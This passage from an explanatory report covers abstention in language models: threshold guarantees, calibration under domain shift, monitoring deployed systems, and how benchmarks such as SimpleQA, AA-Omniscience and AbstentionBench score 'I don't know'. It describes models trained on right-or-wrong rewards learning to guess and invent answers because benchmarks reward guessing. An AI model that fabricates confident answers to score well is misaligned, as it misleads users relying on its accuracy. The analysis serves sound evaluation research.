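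The guarantee substantially reduces coverage. On CommonsenseQA, the larger model met the 20% target while answering almost every question, yet the new method withheld more than a fifth of its answers. Much of this loss comes from choosing the safe threshold with the largest margin, and choosing the one with the highest coverage raised final coverage to 99.97% in this case. Learn then Test, an older method that tests thresholds statistically and gives a high-probability guarantee, kept more answers than the new method in 51 of 60 comparisons. For most developers, a short fixed list of thresholds with a Clopper–Pearson bound is easier to implement and gives a guarantee about the threshold they will use.

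### When the questions change

All these guarantees assume that future questions resemble the graded ones. Suppose a system's returned answers have a 5% error rate on familiar questions and 30% on unfamiliar ones. If answers to unfamiliar questions grow from none to a fifth of the returned answers, the overall error rate doubles to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, even with the same threshold.

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, an early language model, to find answers in SQuAD passages, then tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and one of five other datasets. The model's probabilities were reasonably accurate on SQuAD but too high on the other datasets, so a single threshold let through too many wrong answers to the unfamiliar questions.

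The proposed remedy was a calibrator, a small classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. Its seven inputs were the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the model's five highest answer probabilities. One version trained only on SQuAD questions. Another trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a second dataset. The test used a third dataset that neither the model nor the calibrator had seen. The results are averages over all 20 ways of choosing the second and third datasets.

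| Selection score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Model's own probability, after also training the model on the second dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the second dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the original model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

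More than half of the gain at 80% accuracy came from using a calibrator, and the rest came from training it on some unfamiliar questions. Those questions helped more in training the calibrator than in training the answering model. But the calibrator's ranking was still far from perfect, especially at 90% accuracy.

Kamath and colleagues used the test results to find the thresholds for these coverages. A developer who had set the threshold beforehand on SQuAD would have gotten a different accuracy, probably a lower one. The table therefore measures how well confidence scores rank answers when the questions change, not whether a threshold set beforehand still gives the same accuracy.

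More recent results suggest that a selector or calibration fitted to one dataset often does not transfer to another. Terven and colleagues' selector failed to transfer from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, and Xiao and colleagues had to readjust their judge's probabilities for a new dataset. The main experiments for the three methods from 2026 do not test transfer, because they drew the graded and test questions from the same dataset.

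### Warning signs in operation

Coverage is the easiest measure to monitor because it needs no grading. If a system normally answers 60% of questions, chance alone will rarely move coverage by more than about three points in a batch of 1,000. A larger change suggests that the questions, the model or the scores have changed. Steady coverage is weaker evidence that the system is still working well, because an overconfident model can answer unfamiliar questions as often as familiar ones.

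The developer therefore also has to grade a random sample of returned answers. If the true risk is 5%, a sample of 100 will contain ten or more errors about 2.8% of the time. A developer who checks a sample every week and raises an alarm at ten errors should expect one or two false alarms a year. Waiting for twelve errors would reduce this to about one every four or five years, but a moderate rise in risk would take longer to detect. Grading some withheld answers too will show whether the threshold has become too strict.

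An acceptable average error rate can hide a group of questions with many errors. If a tenth of the returned answers concern drug doses and 30% of those are wrong, the overall error rate is still 5% when 2.2% of the other answers are wrong. The developer should separate the sample by topic, language and source, and may need a different threshold for each important group. Each group then needs its own graded sample, with at least 59 returned answers for a 5% limit.

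The threshold needs a new check before release after any change to the model, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the sampling method. Zellinger and Thomson found that asking models to reason step by step made their confidence less useful for abstention on TruthfulQA, although such prompts often improve answers.

When a check fails, the developer can raise the threshold as a stopgap, but should confirm on graded answers that this lowers the error rate. The lasting fix is to grade answers to a sample of the new questions and repeat the procedure. If right answers still tend to score higher than wrong ones, choosing a new threshold is enough. If their scores are similar, the model that produces the scores needs retraining with some of the new questions included, as in Kamath and colleagues' calibrator.

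Sometimes no threshold meets the target at a useful coverage. The developer can then improve the model's answers or its confidence score, relax the target, or pass doubtful questions to a person or a stronger model. Zellinger and Thomson chained three Llama 3 models to pass questions on. Each of the first two answered if its confidence was high, abstained for the whole chain if it was very low, and otherwise passed the question to the next model. When allowed to abstain on 20% of MMLU questions, the chain cut the largest model's error rate by 30%. Its five thresholds gave more than 50 million possible settings. After searching that many, a developer needs to check the winning setting's error rate on questions not used in the search.

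## How public benchmarks score abstention and what current models do

Most public benchmarks give an abstention the same score as a wrong answer, so a model with a carefully set abstention threshold may still rank below one that always guesses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring is a main reason language models still invent answers.

### Why guessing pays

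Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and abstaining earns 0, so even a very unlikely guess is worth making. This is the cost rule with penalty L = 0. A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 people it has no information about will get about three right and outscore a model that abstains. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The proof also covers models that can search the web, since a search sometimes finds nothing.

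They argue that models already make such errors after pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Their proof turns the model into a classifier, which calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff. If nobody could learn to separate valid statements of some kind from invalid ones, the model must sometimes produce invalid ones. On a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors,

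error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ.

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible wrong ones. For a birthday, V/E is tiny because 364 dates are wrong. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability of statements above the cutoff under the model and their total probability in its training text. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small.

For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text. If 20% do, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, because the number of facts seen once is a standard estimate of how much remains unseen. The exact bound subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, which is 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion.

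These bounds apply to a model straight after pretraining. Later training can teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system made of a database of answers and a calculator would never invent an answer if it replied "I don't know" to all other questions. They blame the benchmarks for the errors that remain after this later training.

### What the survey found

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Eight of the ten came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

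WildBench, which uses a language model to rate replies to real user requests from 1 to 10, was the exception. But it gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so an invented answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but a model could get a perfect score of 0 on this metric by answering every question wrongly and giving each answer a confidence of 0%.

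Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the HELM project has hundreds of other tests, some of which accept "I don't know" as the right answer. Kalai and colleagues took the ten from popular leaderboards because they think the field pays attention to relatively few benchmarks. As further evidence, they note that Google and OpenAI have published their models' results on several of the ten. They doubt that more tests for invented answers would help while well-known benchmarks still reward guessing.

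### Stating the penalty in the question

Their remedy is to keep the existing questions and add an instruction. It tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the cost rule again, except that the model now sees the threshold. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

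Error penalties are an old idea, used in several school and university entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated because developers otherwise can't agree on how cautious a model should be, and different levels of caution can score best under different penalties. With a stated penalty, one model could score best at every t by adjusting how often it answers, which they call behavioral calibration. An evaluator can check for it by comparing right and wrong answers across several values of t.

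*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) has since made this argument in *Nature*. The paper's code, described in *Reproducing the experiments*, runs four leading models on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions under different instructions about abstaining.

Experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Moon, and Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that models may not follow a stated threshold well. The new scoring would expose poor compliance, so this is not an argument against it. But a low score could mean either that the model's estimates of its own correctness are inaccurate or that it does not follow the instruction.

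A harder objection is that evaluations cause invented answers only indirectly, when developers train or select models to score well on them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that summarizes the research, concedes this. Training on a right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstentions in Wei and colleagues' experiments, as predicted, but the proof can't establish how much leaderboards influence the rewards that companies choose.

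Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally serious, doesn't account for partly hedged answers, and can't be used to score a reply to an ambiguous question when the intended meaning isn't in the prompt.

### One set of answers under four scores

Suppose a model drafts 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong. Systems A, B and C all use this model and the same selection score, but A has no threshold and C has the strictest. The last column is the share of non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than abstentions.

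| System | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Accuracy | Right − wrong | Right − 3 × wrong | Wrong share of non-correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 20 | −60 | 100% |
| B | 50 | 15 | 35 | 50% | 35 | 5 | 30% |
| C | 21 | 4 | 75 | 21% | 17 | 9 | 5% |

A ranks first on accuracy, B ranks first when an error loses 1 point, and C ranks first when an error loses 3 points or when systems are ranked by the last column. All three have the same AUROC and AUACC, so a benchmark can give very different ranks to systems that differ only in their thresholds.

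The last column, known as the hallucination rate in some benchmarks, differs from selective risk (23% for B) and can rise when a model improves. If B learned the answers to 10 of the questions it abstains on, its 15 errors would be divided by 40 non-correct responses instead of 50, and its rate would rise from 30% to 37.5%.

### SimpleQA

SimpleQA sorts responses to short factual questions into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. OpenAI uses results from its GPT-5 system card to compare o4-mini, an older reasoning model, with gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small version of GPT-5. The last three rows can be calculated from the first three.

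| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Selective accuracy | 46% | 24% |
| Right − wrong | −4 | −51 |
| Wrong share of non-correct responses | 33% | 99% |

On a leaderboard that shows only accuracy, o4-mini would rank first because it gave 2 more right answers per 100 questions than the other model. It also gave 49 more wrong answers, so it is the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1/25 of the credit for a right one. If each right answer earned 1 point and each wrong answer lost 1 point, neither model would outscore one that always abstained.

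OpenAI released the model with the lower accuracy in this comparison, so leaderboard accuracy isn't the only factor in which models get released. SimpleQA is becoming less useful for measuring abstention because, as OpenAI notes, some models now answer nearly all of its questions correctly, which leaves few on which they should abstain.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, runs a harder benchmark that penalizes errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). It has 6,000 questions, which a language model wrote from authoritative sources, on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that always abstains gets 0. At launch in November 2025, only three models scored above 0.

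The current version has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published, and added new ones, so scores aren't comparable with those from the earlier version. A model judge labels each response correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Partial answers count as neither right nor wrong in the net score, but they count in the denominator of the hallucination rate.

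Artificial Analysis highlights the leaders on each measure separately. Any two of accuracy, net score and hallucination rate determine the third and the share of wrong answers. For example, if the net score is S and the hallucination rate is h, accuracy is (S + 100h)/(1 + h). The first two rows of the next table combine figures from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as of 1 November 2026. The other rows are for the original questions. For GPT-5.5, the accuracy comes from Artificial Analysis and the hallucination rate from a press report of its results, Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato*. Words in brackets are the models' effort settings.

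| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Withheld or partial | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | v1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Grok 4 | v1 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 0 | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high) | v1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |

Rounding makes the first row add up to 101%.

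Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the new version, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score. Fable would overtake Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a right one. Carbon's lead of 8 points is too large to be luck on 3,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 (max) has the second-highest net score, 48, but its 2-point lead over Fable could be chance, since Fable's score has a margin of error of about 3 points either way from sampling alone.

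For some models, the published figures only give limits on the shares of right and wrong answers. Opus 5.5 at that setting is outside the top three for accuracy, so it got at most 66% right and at most about 18% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon (high) has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but isn't among the top three by net score, so it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and between 2% and 4% incorrectly. The rest, at least half, were abstentions or partial answers. GPT-6 Astra (high) led the original version in early September 2026 with a net score of 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Its accuracy was at most 65%, so at most about 21% of its responses were wrong.

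Ten months earlier, the best score on the original questions was only 4.8, so leading models have improved a great deal. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's first place to a low hallucination rate and the high rankings of OpenAI and xAI to accuracy. A year later, Anthropic's Fable has the highest accuracy, and two Google models have the lowest hallucination rates.

A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence of a model's quality. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the September list, at 1%, and a program that refused every question would get 0%. Among larger models, Grok 4.20 set a record in early 2026, but The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that it was well behind its main competitors in general ability.

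Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted average of nine tests. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. This answers Kalai and colleagues' call for major leaderboards to stop ignoring abstention, but the formula can lower a model's score for replacing abstentions with right answers. Suppose Fable did this on 1% of the questions. Its higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to the index, but its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71% and subtract 0.11. On these rounded figures, its index score would fall slightly. The net score avoids this flaw because each new right answer raises it.

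### AbstentionBench

Nearly all the questions in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience have an answer, so a model that knew enough would rarely need to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions where more knowledge may not help. Its 20 datasets include questions that have no known answer, are underspecified or subjective, or rely on false premises or outdated information.

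AbstentionBench tested 20 leading models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Fine-tuning a model to reason step by step made it 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training concentrates on. One explanation is that this training mostly rewards reaching a final answer, which would be the incentive Kalai and colleagues describe.

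*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a question is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, a probe on the hidden states might detect some unanswerable questions that the model goes on to answer.

These results describe models from the first half of 2025 and may not hold for current ones. Reasoning doesn't always prevent abstention. For example, gpt-5-thinking-mini reasons before it answers and abstained on half of SimpleQA. But SimpleQA tests gaps in knowledge, so this result doesn't show that the model would notice a false premise. Pan and colleagues later compared two training methods, TIAR and TruthRL, on AbstentionBench and found no clear difference.

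### One point on the curve

All these benchmarks record a single decision per question, to answer or to abstain, so each model gets one coverage and one selective risk, a single point on the risk-coverage curve. AUROC and AUACC need a score that ranks the answers, and a model that replies "I don't know" provides neither a score nor an answer to grade.

On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48 of every 100 questions and got 22 right. To match that at the same coverage, o4-mini would have to keep 22 of its 24 right answers among its 48 most confident ones. That would take a nearly perfect selection score, so gpt-5-thinking-mini is very probably better at this coverage.

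The result for Carbon and Fable is less certain. If everything in the "withheld or partial" column was an abstention, Carbon answered 63 of every 100 questions and Fable answered 90. To match Carbon, Fable would have to withhold 27 more answers, about 17 of them wrong. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, this requires an AUROC of about 0.91. Only a few confidence scores have reached that level on TriviaQA, and the published figures don't show whether Fable's would.

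The label "not attempted" also doesn't record why a model abstained. A model that declines a question about drug doses on safety grounds would probably get the same label as one that declines because it doesn't know the answer.

Benchmark owners could fill much of this gap by requiring an answer and a confidence score for every question. The standard prompt for Humanity's Last Exam already asks for both. Anyone with the individual responses could then compute AUROC and AUACC, although many models state the same few round numbers. Asking each question at several stated penalties, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would instead give several points on the curve, but it would require running the benchmark once for each penalty.
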